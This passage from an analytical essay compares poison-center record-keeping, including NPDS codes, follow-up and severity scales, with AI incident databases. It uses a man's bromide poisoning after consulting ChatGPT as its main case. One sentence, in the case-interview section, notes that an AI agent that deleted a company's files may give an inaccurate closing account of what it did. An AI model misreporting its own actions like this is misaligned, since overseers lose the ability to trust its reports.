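Only the configuration code would require anything new from companies. The time of use is very easy to collect, and a company that keeps a history of its updates could use it to work out the version later. AIID's incident date is not a reliable substitute because it can be a publication date, as it is for the bromide case. Anyone who looked up the version of ChatGPT in service on that day would probably find one that the man had never used.

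### Two reports about one chatbot

Suppose two people ask a chatbot called Juniper what to do after missing a dose of heart medicine. It tells both to take a double dose, and both become ill. Between the two conversations, on 10 March, the developer released a version that was supposed to refer such questions to a pharmacist.

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Product and access | Juniper, phone app | Juniper, phone app |
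| Time of use | 3 March, 21:10 UTC | 20 April, 08:45 UTC |
| Model version | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Configuration code | J-0117 | J-0131 |
| Source of the version | Exported log | Screenshot |

Under AIID's present fields, both incidents would have the same developer, system and classes, and an editor could reasonably record B as a variant of A. The developer might also dismiss B as another case of a fault it had already fixed. The version shows that B happened after the repair, so either the repair didn't work or the new version had a fault of its own, and the two possibilities need different tests.

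The identifier would also help if the reports arrived out of order. If A became public only in June, through a lawsuit, a reader might think the problem had returned. The time and version would show that A belonged to the period before the repair.

Finer codes split cases between versions, which leaves fewer under each and can hide a pattern. Poison centers avoid this by counting at more than one level, and an AI database could do the same. A search for Juniper would return both reports, and a search for J-0131 would return only report B.

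### Secrecy, silent updates and open models

Companies often treat their hidden instructions and filters as trade secrets, and a detailed description of the filters could help people evade them. The configuration code would not have to reveal either. Like a UFI, it could be meaningless to the public and still show that two people had used different configurations. It would reveal how often the company made changes, but that seems a minor disclosure.

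The case for filing the full details in advance is weaker for AI than for chemicals. A poison center needs the ingredients within minutes to treat a patient. The people running an incident database mostly need to know whether two cases involved the same configuration, so the company could keep the details and give them to an investigator after a serious incident. But then the company would have to preserve them, and a regulator would need the power to demand them.

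Silent updates are a harder problem. A large service may change its instructions several times a week, and it may test two versions on different users at once, in which case the time of use would not identify the version. A new code for every change could leave most codes with at most one reported case. The EU avoids some of this by letting concentrations vary within limits before a company needs a new UFI. Such limits are harder to set for AI, because one added sentence in the instructions can change how a chatbot handles a whole subject. It would probably be better to have software generate a code for every configuration and let analysts group related ones afterwards. Outsiders would still depend on the company to apply the codes honestly, unless an auditor could check the codes against the company's records.

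Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fall largely outside the proposal. An unmodified copy is easy to identify, because software can compute a fingerprint of the file and compare it with that of the published original. But people also retrain these models, compress them to fit smaller computers or remove their safeguards, and each change produces a different fingerprint. Someone using a modified model for fraud will not supply a code, just as the maker of a counterfeit pill will not print a genuine UFI on the packet. For a fraud that used a cloned voice, AIID's broad class "voice cloning technology" may be the most precise entry the evidence supports.

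## How experts correct a caller's account

A parent who says "my daughter drank floor cleaner" may have seen only an open bottle and a wet shirt. The girl may have drunk nothing, something else, or much less than the parent fears. The specialist therefore treats the first description as a starting point, revises the case record as the parent answers questions, and may revise it again after a follow-up call.

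### The specialist's questions

US centers use a standard record with 47 data fields and a space for notes (*Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths*). In Florida, the charting software prompts the specialist to ask for each standard item (*Poisonings with Suicidal Intent Aged 0–21 Years Reported to Poison Centers 2003–12*). The prompts keep the specialist from forgetting to ask for details such as the patient's weight, but the specialist still has to notice when an answer doesn't fit the others.

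The label is usually the best place to start. "Floor cleaner" could mean a ready-to-use spray or a concentrate that has to be diluted, and the concentrate may cause burns when the spray would only irritate. For a medicine, the specialist also needs the strength printed on the pack.

Callers' estimates of how much was swallowed often change under questioning. A parent who says a child drank half a bottle may be judging by how empty it looks. If the specialist asks how full it was that morning and how much is on the floor, half a bottle may turn out to be a mouthful. The estimate can also go up, as when someone who admits to "a few" tablets counts the empty spaces in the pack.

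Experts use the patient's age and weight to interpret the amount swallowed. Five chewable tablets, each with 160 mg of the painkiller acetaminophen, contain 800 mg in total. That is an ordinary dose for a 70 kg adult, at about 11 mg per kilogram of body weight. For a 12 kg toddler, it is about 67 mg per kilogram, more than four times the usual single dose.

The time matters because some poisons act slowly. A person can feel well for hours after an acetaminophen overdose and still develop liver damage. Doctors decide whether to give the antidote partly by using a chart that relates the drug's level in the blood to the hours since a single overdose. The chart doesn't work for someone who has taken slightly too much every few hours for three days, but that person may also say, "I took too much Tylenol." *Using a decision tree algorithm*, a study of NPDS records, tested whether software could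 tell the two patterns apart.

Callers can also be wrong about how the poison entered the body. A child reported to have swallowed lamp oil may have breathed some of it into the lungs, where it does more harm than in the stomach. A farm worker reported to have breathed in a pesticide may still be absorbing it through the skin from soaked clothes.

Finally, the specialist asks what symptoms the patient has, when they began and how the exposure happened. If the girl was already vomiting the night before she found the bottle, the cleaner can't have started the vomiting.

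### Training and supervision

Specialists need 1,200 hours in a poison center and 2,000 human exposure cases before they can take the national certification examination, according to Gummin and colleagues. The hours amount to about 30 weeks of full-time work. In 2004, the National Academies gave the requirement as 2,000 hours and 2,000 calls. The three-hour examination covers taking a patient's history, calculations, drugs, household products and pesticides. Specialists must retake it every seven years, the Maryland Poison Center says.

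The National Academies found that recruits needed between three months and a year of lectures, reading, hospital rounds and supervised calls before they took calls alone. There was no standard curriculum, so training could differ between centers. After that, they can still call a medical toxicologist, a physician who specializes in poisoning, at any hour. Centers can also consult outside experts, such as mycologists for mushrooms and herpetologists for snakes. Supervisors review cases and monitor calls to check the quality of the work.

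Most of the 2,000 cases will be mild, which is useful because a specialist who has handled hundreds of harmless exposures to household cleaners is more likely to notice when a child's symptoms are too severe for the product the parent has named.

### Codes that record a correction

NPDS has 19 codes for the reason for an exposure, and the choice between them can depend entirely on the patient's motive. If a man takes too many sleeping tablets because he forgot his earlier dose, the code is "therapeutic error". If he wanted to get high, it is "intentional abuse", and if he probably meant to harm himself, it is "suspected suicidal". The drug and dose may be the same in all three cases, but a clearer label could prevent only the first.

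This is also where the specialist depends most on the caller. The Florida study, which examined cases in people up to age 21, states that the caller reports whether an exposure was a suspected suicide attempt and that the specialist doesn't determine this. A search for cases coded as suspected suicide attempts would therefore miss a teenager's attempt if the family kept describing the overdose as an accident.

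Two other codes record that the caller's explanation was wrong. Both belong to the field for medical outcome.

"Unrelated effect" means the exposure was probably not responsible for the symptoms. The girl may have licked some floor cleaner, but her vomiting came from a stomach infection. To decide whether a symptom was related to an exposure, the acetaminophen study checked whether the symptom's timing and severity fitted the exposure and whether the substance was known to cause it. A physician also had to assess the connection.

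"Confirmed nonexposure" covers cases such as when a grandfather thinks a child has eaten his heart pills and later finds all of them under the sofa. There were 5,082 confirmed nonexposures in 2024, one for every 412 human exposures.

Callers are almost certainly mistaken more often than the count of confirmed nonexposures indicates. The definition of a confirmed nonexposure requires "reliable and objective evidence" that no exposure took place, and a specialist's doubts are not enough. Nobody can prove that a toddler found beside an open bottle did not take a sip, so the case remains a suspected exposure. Gummin and colleagues leave confirmed nonexposures out of their annual analysis, so these cases don't inflate the number of poisonings, but NPDS still keeps a count that anyone can see.

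### How accurate are the corrected records?

Questioning works best when the caller can go and look at the bottle. It helps less when the caller has misread the evidence, as even professionals can. In *Inaccuracy of ECG interpretations reported to the poison center*, Prosser, Smith and colleagues studied calls about patients who had had an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. They included every case in which the poison center had both the caller's interpretation and a faxed copy of the tracing. A heart specialist who did not know the caller's interpretation read the same tracing, and a panel of toxicologists considered the disagreements. The study found inaccuracies in the callers' interpretations. A poison specialist who has only the telephone description could follow every coding rule and still record such an error.

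Experts can resolve this by asking for the tracing. They can also ask for laboratory results and photographs of labels, which a caller can now send from a phone. A hospital chart is a less independent check than it seems, because the doctor may have taken the name and amount of the drug from the same patient who spoke to the poison center. If so, agreement between the two records shows only that the patient told the same story twice. A blood test can confirm the substance without relying on the patient, but it rarely shows why the patient took it.

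There is less evidence about the specialists' own mistakes. In 2004 the National Academies found only limited data on how well poison centers managed their cases, and essentially none on whether the centers' work reduced illness or death. Some researchers had tested staff with structured, simulated cases, where answers can be compared with a known truth, but nobody had studied this as a method of routine quality control.

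Outside reviewers check reports of deaths and send queries back to the center that wrote them. Gummin and colleagues write that the Kansas center won an award for the highest overall quality of fatality reports in 2022, with a score of 5.56 out of a possible 12 across 18 cases. The best center's reports on its most serious cases earned less than half the available points, so the records of ordinary cases, which no outsider reviews, probably have gaps too.

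### The bromide case as a poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a man with bromide poisoning whose first account was misleading. He blamed his neighbor and mentioned no medicines or supplements.

His blood tests were misleading too. They seemed to show too much chloride, at 126 mmol/L compared with a normal maximum of 108, even though he had spent three months trying to avoid it. The hospital measured chloride with a common type of electrode that reads falsely high when blood contains a lot of bromide. His anion gap, a calculated difference between positive and negative ions in the blood, also didn't fit a real excess of chloride. It is normally above zero, and his was −21.

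The doctors considered several causes, including heavy metals, and consulted poison control. Tests for salicylate (the aspirin family) and blood fats were normal, which left bromide as the most likely explanation. A bromide test eventually measured 1,700 mg per liter, more than 200 times the top of the reference range.

That test identified the poison but not how he came to take it. The result could have been the same if a neighbor had been adding bromide to his food. Once he had improved, the man explained that he had read about the harmful effects of table salt, found only advice on cutting down sodium, and decided to remove the chloride instead. He had studied nutrition in college and regarded this as a personal experiment.

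If a specialist had coded the man's first account and then corrected it, the NPDS entries might have changed as follows:

| Field | From his first account | After the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Unknown | Sodium bromide |
| Route | Unknown | Swallowed |
| Duration | Unknown | Chronic, about three months |
| Reason | Malicious | Intentional misuse |
| Medical outcome | Not yet known | Probably moderate effect |

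In NPDS, "intentional misuse" means deliberate, incorrect use of a substance for reasons other than a psychotropic effect such as a high. The term may sound harsh for someone who was trying to improve his health, but it applies because the man chose to eat the bromide, even though he didn't foresee the poisoning. "Unintentional misuse" would fit only if the exposure itself had been unplanned.

None of the 19 reason codes shows where a patient got a bad idea. A man would receive the same code whether he followed advice from a chatbot, a magazine or a friend. An analyst could find this case by searching for bromide, but could find it by searching for AI only if the specialist mentioned ChatGPT in the notes.

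### The same case as an AI incident

An AIID editor starts with the AI system instead. Under Atherton and McGregor's rules, OpenAI is the developer, ChatGPT is the implicated system, and the man belongs to a harmed class such as "chatbot users". The editor records the sodium bromide in the description because AIID has no field for a poison, and then has to decide whether ChatGPT was causally involved.

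Under the but-for test, the harm must have been unlikely to happen without the AI, but the AI need not be the main cause. If the man's account is accurate, his case probably passes. He had already decided to give up chloride and might have found bromide through an ordinary web search. But he had found no substitute in his reading before he consulted ChatGPT, and his doctors thought it highly unlikely that a medical expert would have mentioned sodium bromide to someone looking for one.

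His account is hard to verify because his doctors never saw the chat. They inferred from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, but they thought the answer had probably referred to another purpose, such as cleaning. In their own test, the chatbot's reply included a note that context mattered but no question about why they wanted to know.

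News reports treated this uncertainty differently. FOX 10 Phoenix's *ChatGPT dietary advice sends man to hospital with dangerous chemical poisoning* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested the swap, although it adds that the suggestion was probably meant for other uses. Psychiatric Times' *Bromine and Bromism* (2025) criticizes a New York Post headline for sensationalizing the case, but its own summary describes the man as "following AI advice". AIID's title keeps the word "reportedly".

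Atherton and McGregor give editors rules for matching their wording to the evidence. Editors write "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for an allegation in a source or a pending lawsuit. They may state an event directly if the company admits it, but must stay cautious about anything the company still disputes. They may also state a formal finding by a court or regulator directly. After a settlement without an admission, editors still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. If people disagree about whether a video is AI-generated, editors say who made the judgment.

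The rules protect people and companies from unproven accusations, but readers can't tell from "reportedly" which part of an account is uncertain. In the bromide case, a laboratory confirmed the poisoning, but the chatbot's answer is known only from one man's memory. An editor could use the same word for an incident known only from an anonymous post, even if nobody had confirmed the harm. Separate ratings for the harm, the AI's involvement and the link between them would be more informative, and an editor could assign them from the sources already attached.

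AIID can correct a record when better evidence appears. If the man's chat log surfaced and contained a clear warning against eating bromide, an editor would have to revise the description. If the log did not mention bromide, nothing would support the claim that AI was involved, and Atherton and McGregor say that such a record may need to be reclassified or removed. Removing it would keep the incident count accurate but hide the mistake. A category modeled on confirmed nonexposure, such as "AI involvement ruled out", would let researchers see how often AI was wrongly blamed in a first report.

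### What an AI case interviewer should ask

An interviewer could have asked the man for the missing facts, while an editor has to wait for someone to publish them. The table applies the main questions to his case.

| Question | What is known | What a fuller answer could show |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did you type, and what was the reply? | Only his recollection | Whether ChatGPT offered bromide as food or mentioned it for another use |
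| Which version answered? | 3.5 or 4.0, judging by the dates | Whether a later version still gives the same answer |
| Which settings, saved memories or earlier messages could have affected the reply? | Unknown | Whether ChatGPT had information about his diet |
| What else did you read, and whom did you ask? | Material on reducing sodium | Whether he had also seen bromide mentioned elsewhere |
| What did you do next? | He bought sodium bromide online and used it for three months | Whether he ignored a warning, or asked ChatGPT about his symptoms |

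The most useful record is a complete transcript, exported from the service if possible. A screenshot may leave out the message where the user said the question was for a chemistry class, or the one where the chatbot advised seeing a doctor. The export should include dates and times, which also help identify the chatbot's version. For an AI agent that deleted a company's files, the equivalent is the log of its actions, along with the permissions it had, because its closing message about what it did may be inaccurate.

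The order of the questions also matters, because "Did ChatGPT tell you to do this?" invites the person to blame ChatGPT. The interviewer can first ask "Where did you get the idea?" and ask about chatbots afterwards. Some people will exaggerate the AI's part because it makes their own decision look less foolish, and others will be too embarrassed to mention it. The but-for test also requires asking what the person would have done without the chatbot, and people are not very reliable about that even when they are trying to be honest.

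In mental health cases, an interviewer would need to ask about the time before the AI was involved. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), in *You're Not Crazy*, point out that it remains unclear how many of the psychosis cases reported in the media are new illnesses and how many are existing ones that became worse. Their own patient was a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who developed delusions while using a chatbot. An interviewer would need to check for any such history, preferably with medical records or a relative as well as the patient, and ask about sleep, medicines and recreational drugs. If the delusions began before the person first used the chatbot, it can't have started them, though it may have made them worse.

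### Privacy, cost and control of the logs

A full transcript can reveal far more than a poison specialist's record. Somebody who asks a chatbot about salt may, in the same conversation, discuss a divorce, an employer or a friend's illness, which the friend has not agreed to share. But if users cut whatever they consider private, they may remove the message that explains the chatbot's answer. As a compromise, the interviewer could read the whole conversation alongside the user, record the coded facts and keep only the relevant passages. Later reviewers would have to trust the interviewer's selection, so a second person should check it in serious cases.

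By the time doctors identify a slow poisoning, the patient's conversation with the AI may be months old, and the patient may have deleted it. Even a complete export from the patient's account will normally lack the hidden instructions and safety filters, which only the company can supply.

Companies have reasons to say little. For *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromide case. A spokesperson referred the reporter to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but this didn't settle what ChatGPT had written. The published case did not name the man, and OpenAI should not give a reporter a patient's conversation without his consent. An interviewer working with the patient could get that consent and ask the company to confirm that a transcript was genuine. The company could still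 refuse, particularly if it expected a lawsuit.

The interviews themselves would not be very expensive. If finding the right person, interviewing them and writing it up took a working day per incident, two full-time interviewers could have covered all 109 incidents that AIID's editors added between February and April 2026. But many of those days would have been wasted, since victims of old or foreign incidents can be hard to trace and some would not want to talk. It would make more sense to start with recent cases in which someone was seriously harmed and the AI's role was in doubt.

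Experience would be harder to obtain than money. A poison specialist handles more cases before the certification examination than AIID has recorded in total, and no AI interviewer could see that many serious cases in a few months. Simulated cases with known answers would help. So would a regular supply of minor problems, because someone who has seen only disasters has little basis for recognizing an ordinary mistake.

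## Measuring severity

Once a specialist has established what a patient took, the center has to record how ill it made them. NPDS calls this grade the medical outcome. It separates the few seriously ill patients from the many worried callers, but only if someone found out what happened to them.

### The NPDS medical outcomes

Five grades cover most patients whose outcome the center knows. The table gives each grade's definition and 2022 count, both from Gummin and colleagues, along with a clinical example.

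| Medical outcome | Meaning | Example | Cases in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | No signs or symptoms | A toddler licks floor cleaner and stays well | 341,689 (16.5%) |
| Minor effect | Slight symptoms that generally pass quickly and leave no disability or disfigurement | Drowsiness, or a cough that soon stops | 314,170 (15.2%) |
| Moderate effect | More pronounced, longer or more widespread symptoms that usually need some treatment but don't threaten life or leave disability | A single brief seizure that responds readily to treatment | 165,292 (8.0%) |
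| Major effect | Life-threatening symptoms, or significant lasting disability or disfigurement | Repeated seizures, or breathing so weak that the patient needs a tube in the windpipe | 38,739 (1.9%) |
| Death | Death from the exposure or a direct complication of it | Fatal liver failure after an acetaminophen overdose | 2,072 (0.1%) |

Reviewers later judge separately whether the exposure really caused each death.

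The grade depends on the patient's symptoms, not on how dangerous the exposure was. If a teenager takes a potentially fatal overdose, receives an antidote in time and never develops symptoms, the grade is "no effect".

Specialists can code up to 169 signs, symptoms and abnormal test results. They mark each as related to the exposure, unrelated or unknown, which helps keep a coincidental illness from raising the severity grade. In 2022, they marked 76% of the coded effects as related and 14% as unknown.

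Specialists also record how long the effects lasted. About three-quarters of minor effects cleared up within 24 hours, while more than half of major effects lasted longer than a day. Specialists expected the effects to be permanent in 127 minor and 103 moderate cases, which seems to contradict the grades, since neither allows for lasting disability or disfigurement. Some of these patients may have had a permanent effect too slight to count as a disability, and others may have the wrong code.

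### Three codes for cases without a known outcome

Centers do not learn the outcome of every case, and NPDS has three codes for those they don't follow to the end:

- **Not followed, judged as nontoxic exposure.** The substance was harmless, the amount was insignificant, or the route made an effect unlikely. A child who has chewed a crayon would normally get this code. Specialists used it for 174,970 cases in 2022, or 8.5%.
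- **Not followed, minimal clinical effects possible.** The specialist expected a minor effect at most, as when a child swallows a little dish soap and might get an upset stomach. This was the commonest outcome code of all, with 884,717 cases, or 43%.
- **Unable to follow, judged as a potentially toxic exposure.** The center lost contact with the patient, the patient refused further calls, or nobody followed the case, and the result could have been moderate, major or fatal. A man who says he has taken a bottle of sleeping tablets and then hangs up would belong here. There were 86,068 such cases, or 4.2%.

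Most of the remaining cases had effects that the specialist thought unrelated to the exposure.

The first two codes are predictions, and they make up a large part of the total for mild outcomes. In 2022, as in 2024, about 83% of exposures were nontoxic or minimally toxic, or had at most a minor effect. But centers had not followed 62% of those cases. The specialists were probably right about nearly all of them, since an exposure such as chewing a crayon seldom needs a second call. Still, the 83% figure combines patients known to be well with patients whom a specialist expected to be well.

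The third code keeps possible serious poisonings from being counted as harmless. In 2022, these lost patients made up 7.8% of intentional exposures and 2.9% of unintentional ones. Intentional exposures are also far more dangerous. *National poison center statistics, 2024* reports that 7.6% of them ended in a major effect or death, compared with 0.3% of unintentional exposures. An analyst who deleted the lost cases would therefore probably underestimate how many people came to serious harm.

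### Why severity depends on follow-up

Poison centers made more than 2,512,000 follow-up contacts in 2022 and followed 44.4% of human exposure cases, according to Gummin and colleagues. About 20% of human exposure cases had one follow-up contact and 24% had more than one, with as many as 114 for a single case. Cases with documented follow-up averaged 2.81 contacts. These figures are approximate because the centers used five record systems, which did not all count contacts in the same way.

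Specialists reserve most follow-up calls for patients who may need them. In 2022 they judged two-thirds of exposures in children under six to be trivial and did not follow them, compared with about a quarter of exposures in teenagers. One follow-up call for every case judged trivial would have added more than a million calls, an increase of about 42%, and most would have confirmed that the patient was fine.

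A severity grade based on the first call to a poison center can be badly wrong because some harm appears only later, such as liver damage from an acetaminophen overdose.

*Specialist discrimination of toxic exposure severity at a poison control center* (2009) tested early severity judgments in 22,576 human exposures at one US center. Specialists predicted the severity during the first call and assigned the medical outcome when they closed the case. Their predictions usually ranked the worse of two cases higher, scoring 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But they missed 32% of the cases that turned out to be moderate, major or fatal, and identified only 62% of the major effects.

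The 32% is a share of the serious cases, not of the cases judged trivial. The researchers left out cases that nobody had followed, so the results cannot show how many of those were serious. A specialist who closed a case may also have known the original prediction, which could have made the two ratings agree more often than they otherwise would have.

Grading an AI incident's severity from the first news story is harder than grading a poisoning by phone, because poison control specialists can at least question the caller. AIID's editors may add later articles to an incident, but only if journalists are still interested enough to write them. Journalists will probably follow up on a large fraud by covering the trial, but they probably won't report the gradual recovery of a person who became delusional.

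### The Poisoning Severity Score

Many poison centers outside the United States use a different scale, the Poisoning Severity Score. Its grades are 0 (no symptoms), 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (severe) and 4 (fatal). The International Programme on Chemical Safety and the Swedish Poisons Information Service developed the score together, according to WHO's *Poisoning Severity Score* (2007). Users look up the patient's signs, symptoms and some laboratory results in a chart arranged by body system. The most severe finding in any system determines the overall grade.

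*Analysis of CT and MR imaging features of the brain*, a study of hydrogen sulfide poisoning, reproduces criteria for grading nervous system symptoms. Drowsiness and dizziness are minor; confusion, hallucinations and infrequent seizures are moderate; and a deep coma or continuous seizures are severe. The bromide patient's psychosis would probably count as moderate under these criteria, which is also the grade the NPDS definitions suggest.

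The two scales are much alike for patients whose course is known, but the Poisoning Severity Score lacks the other scale's three codes for cases without a known outcome. It normally requires follow-up of every case. Users may grade patients on arrival at hospital or at some other point if they say so. *Independent risk factors for clinically significant acute poisoning in children* graded each of 2,345 children at the worst point of the hospital stay. Grades from the emergency department would have been too low for any child who got worse overnight.

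Between 1991 and 1994, the developers tested the score by having fourteen poison centers in various countries independently grade 371 cases involving ten toxic agents. Agreement improved as the developers revised the score, and by the last phase the centers' grades agreed acceptably in at least 80% of cases. That is a respectable result given the uneven quality of the case records, but the centers were helping to develop the score. Later users have sometimes changed the rules or misapplied them. Some criteria also leave room for disagreement, since doctors may differ on how long "prolonged coughing" must last.

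McFarland, Bronstein and colleagues (2017) found a much less favorable result in *Comparison of the Poisoning Severity Score and National Poison Data System schemes*. Four raters independently graded poison center records of 196 dogs, using only the information from the first inquiry. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance predicts and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.31 for the Poisoning Severity Score and 0.34 for the NPDS outcomes. Between the two scales, it was only 0.05.

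The totals were similar even though the two scales often gave the same dog different grades. The raters called 72% of the cases minor on the Poisoning Severity Score and 70% minor on the NPDS scale, so comparing only these percentages would not have revealed the disagreement.

These figures probably understate how well experts can grade human patients. A dog cannot describe its symptoms, the raters had no follow-up information, and kappa tends to be low when most cases belong to one category. Cairns (2017), in *Poisoning severity score*, considered the score the best available way to compare poisonings across substances, patient groups and countries, despite its limitations. The score's designers did not intend it to predict patients' outcomes. Even so, the dog study is a reason to test any new severity scale on individual cases before trusting its totals.

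### CSET's human annotators

The best-known severity scale for AI incidents comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET created the first edition of its incident taxonomy in 2021 and used it to annotate 100 AIID incidents. Two annotators independently classified each incident, colleagues reviewed the results, and a random selection went through a final quality check.

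The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* gives the severity definitions and counts. "Negligible" harm is a minor inconvenience or expense. "Minor" means limited damage to things such as property or civil liberties, and "moderate" includes nonfatal injuries. "Severe" covers the death or grave injury of a small number of people, and "critical" covers many deaths or serious disruption across a country or the world.

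Each definition from "minor" upward also includes harm that nearly happened, so a driverless bus that almost kills a pedestrian gets the same grade as one that kills a pedestrian. A separate field records whether the harm occurred, but the annotators marked 44 incidents as unclear, along with 41 as having caused harm and 15 as near misses.

The severity grades also don't match the recorded deaths well. Annotators recorded a loss of life in eight of the 100 incidents but rated only six incidents as severe. They rated another 93 as moderate, minor, negligible or unclear, so at most one could have been rated critical. At least one fatal incident must therefore have received a grade below severe or no grade. This looks like an error or a disagreement about whether AI caused the death, and a simple automatic check could have flagged the mismatch.

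*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presents a framework based on the experience of this annotation, which took about a year. The framework separates harm that definitely occurred (an event) from harm that had a reasonable probability of occurring (an issue). A near miss is an issue in which harm was imminent. The framework also separates tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological suffering. But it left severity and the number of people affected to future versions.

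CSET's new framework therefore solved one problem of the first edition by separating actual from potential harm, but it had no severity grade to replace the old one. It is unclear whether CSET's staff still annotate AIID incidents, and CSET does not appear to have published how often its annotators agreed. AIID still displays the original severity grades for only about 100 of its more than 1,800 incidents. At the first edition's pace, it would take about a year to annotate as many incidents as AIID's editors added between February and April 2026.

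### A language model as the rater

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adopted much of CSET's scale and uses a language model to apply it. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy*, the tracker rates severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) and adds measurable criteria to CSET's definitions.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version of the tool. The model first read all the reports on an incident, summarized it and identified the harms. It then rated the severity of each harm from a structured list, without seeing the original articles, because Mylius had found that commentary in them caused errors. The tool also stored a short justification for each decision and a confidence rating based on whether the reports contained enough information.

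The first version rated 10 kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy infringement and harm to democratic norms. The current version covers 13 and runs on software from Arcola AI.

A model can grade the whole database and regrade it whenever the criteria change. CSET's annotators would have needed much more money to do either. Reviewers can also check the stored justifications.

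Evidence on the accuracy of the model's severity ratings is limited. In preliminary spot checks, Mylius estimated that they differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. The gap was much wider for some incidents, sometimes because the reports were sparse or contradicted each other. Differences were more common for harms that depend on the wording of a report than for harms reported in numbers.

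A two-point difference on a five-point scale could change a 3 to a catastrophic 5, or make a severe incident look slight. Mylius advised readers to treat the trends as illustrative.

The MIT AI Risk Repository now states that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. But it gives no figure, and one is essential because if two experts agree only as often as the raters of the poisoned dogs did, a model with the same level of agreement is not very accurate. The project's pilot study of eight models and two expert reviewers is the right kind of test. It would be more useful if it reported agreement separately for each kind of harm and for the most serious incidents, where mistakes matter most.

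Better models will probably reduce misreading errors, but they cannot recover facts that no article contains. If a newspaper reports that a fraud victim lost her savings and never mentions that the bank refunded them a month later, even a perfect reading of the article will give the wrong severity. To correct the record, someone has to contact her or the bank has to report the refund.

### An outcome scale for AI incidents

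AI incident databases could use the NPDS outcome categories if they added definitions for harm to people's finances and mental health, and a separate field for harm that could have happened.

The first field, actual harm, would use the NPDS grades. The table shows one way to apply them to three kinds of harm. The financial thresholds are arbitrary, but they depend on the victim's means because a $2,000 loss may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another.

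| Actual harm | Financial | Psychological | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No loss | No noticeable distress | No injury or symptoms |
| Minor | Less than a week's income, or a larger sum refunded within days | Distress that passes within days without treatment | Slight injury or symptoms that soon pass |
| Moderate | A larger loss that the person can make up within a year | Symptoms that need treatment or disrupt work or school, then resolve | Injury or illness that usually needs treatment but doesn't threaten life or leave disability |
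| Major | A loss the person cannot make up within a year, or loss of a home or business | A suicide attempt or lasting disability | Life-threatening injury or illness, or lasting disability |
| Death | Not applicable | Suicide | Death |

Cases without a known outcome would get one of three codes adapted from NPDS: "not followed, judged harmless", "not followed, minor harm at most" and "unable to follow, possibly serious".

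The second field, potential harm, would record the worst likely result if one thing had gone differently, and the recorder would have to name that thing. Without this rule, almost any incident could count as potentially fatal, because someone could imagine a chain of accidents that ends in a death. For the autonomous bus that hit a stone wall in Japan, the recorder would enter "none" for actual physical harm but might enter "death" for potential harm, explaining that a pedestrian could have been standing beside the wall.

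Three cases show how the scale would work. For financial harm, Hoffmann and Frase describe a system that the Dutch tax authority used to look for benefit fraud. The system led the authority to wrongly accuse thousands of families and stop their child care payments, and thousands of households went into debt. For psychological harm, they give the example of a child who watches a violent video on YouTube and begins to cry. The case of physical harm is the man who ate sodium bromide.

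| | Dutch families | Child and video | Bromide patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual harm | Major for families that could not repay their debts within a year; moderate or less for others | Not followed, minor harm at most | Moderate |
| Potential harm | Major, if a family had lacked savings or relatives to borrow from | Moderate, if the child had watched many such videos | Major, if he had gone on eating bromide |
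| What follow-up could establish | How many families belong in each grade | Whether the child had nightmares or avoided school | Whether his symptoms returned after he left hospital |

The Dutch case cannot have a single grade because the families' losses differed. NPDS avoids this problem by recording each person as a separate exposure case. An AI database could keep one record for the incident and list the number of people in each grade, including the number whose outcome is unknown. When an incident affects thousands of families, contacting a random sample would be enough to estimate these numbers.

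The grade in the child's case depends heavily on follow-up. Hoffmann and Frase point out that an observer can see the video and the tears but not the psychological harm. A parent could still report a week later whether the child was sleeping normally. The grade would be "minor" if the child was, and would become "moderate" if the child needed treatment.

Interviewers should follow up when the outcome is likely to be known. For a stolen payment, a call after two weeks might show whether the bank had returned the money, while someone recovering from a delusion might need another call after three months. Some people will not want further contact, so interviewers should ask for permission during the first conversation.

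Before a database adopts the scale, two interviewers should independently grade the same 50 or so records, including some cases with follow-up and some with only a news report. If the interviewers agree much better on the cases with follow-up, the main problem is missing information. If they disagree on both kinds, the definitions need work.

### How lost cases affect the result

Suppose an AI incident service receives 1,000 reports in a year. Its staff follow 400 to a known outcome and find that 40 of them were serious, meaning moderate or worse. They do not follow up on another 450, which they judged trivial from the first conversation. They lose contact with the remaining 150, any of which could have been serious.

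If the trivial judgments are right, at least 40 of the 1,000 cases were serious, because the staff confirmed that many. If all 150 lost cases were also serious, the total would be 190. The true share is therefore between 4% and 19%.

Two simpler calculations each give a single number but rely on an unstated assumption. The first divides the 40 serious cases by the 400 followed cases to get 10%. This would be a fair estimate for all 1,000 cases only if the followed cases were typical, but staff chose them because they looked worse than the trivial ones. The second assumes that lost cases turn out serious as often as followed ones, so 15 of the 150 lost cases would be serious, for a total of 55, or 5.5% of the 1,000. But people may be hard to reach because something bad has happened to them.

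The service could narrow the range by trying harder to reach the lost 150. If it found 100 of them and 10 were serious, the minimum number of serious cases would rise to 50 and the maximum would fall to 100. The range would then be 5% to 10%, a width of five percentage points instead of 15.

The judgments that cases were trivial need checking too. The staff could call a random tenth of those 450 people. Even if all 45 were fine, as many as about 28 of the 450 cases could still have been serious. Adding those 28 to the original 190 would raise the maximum to about 22%. A larger sample, or several years of samples, would give a more precise estimate.

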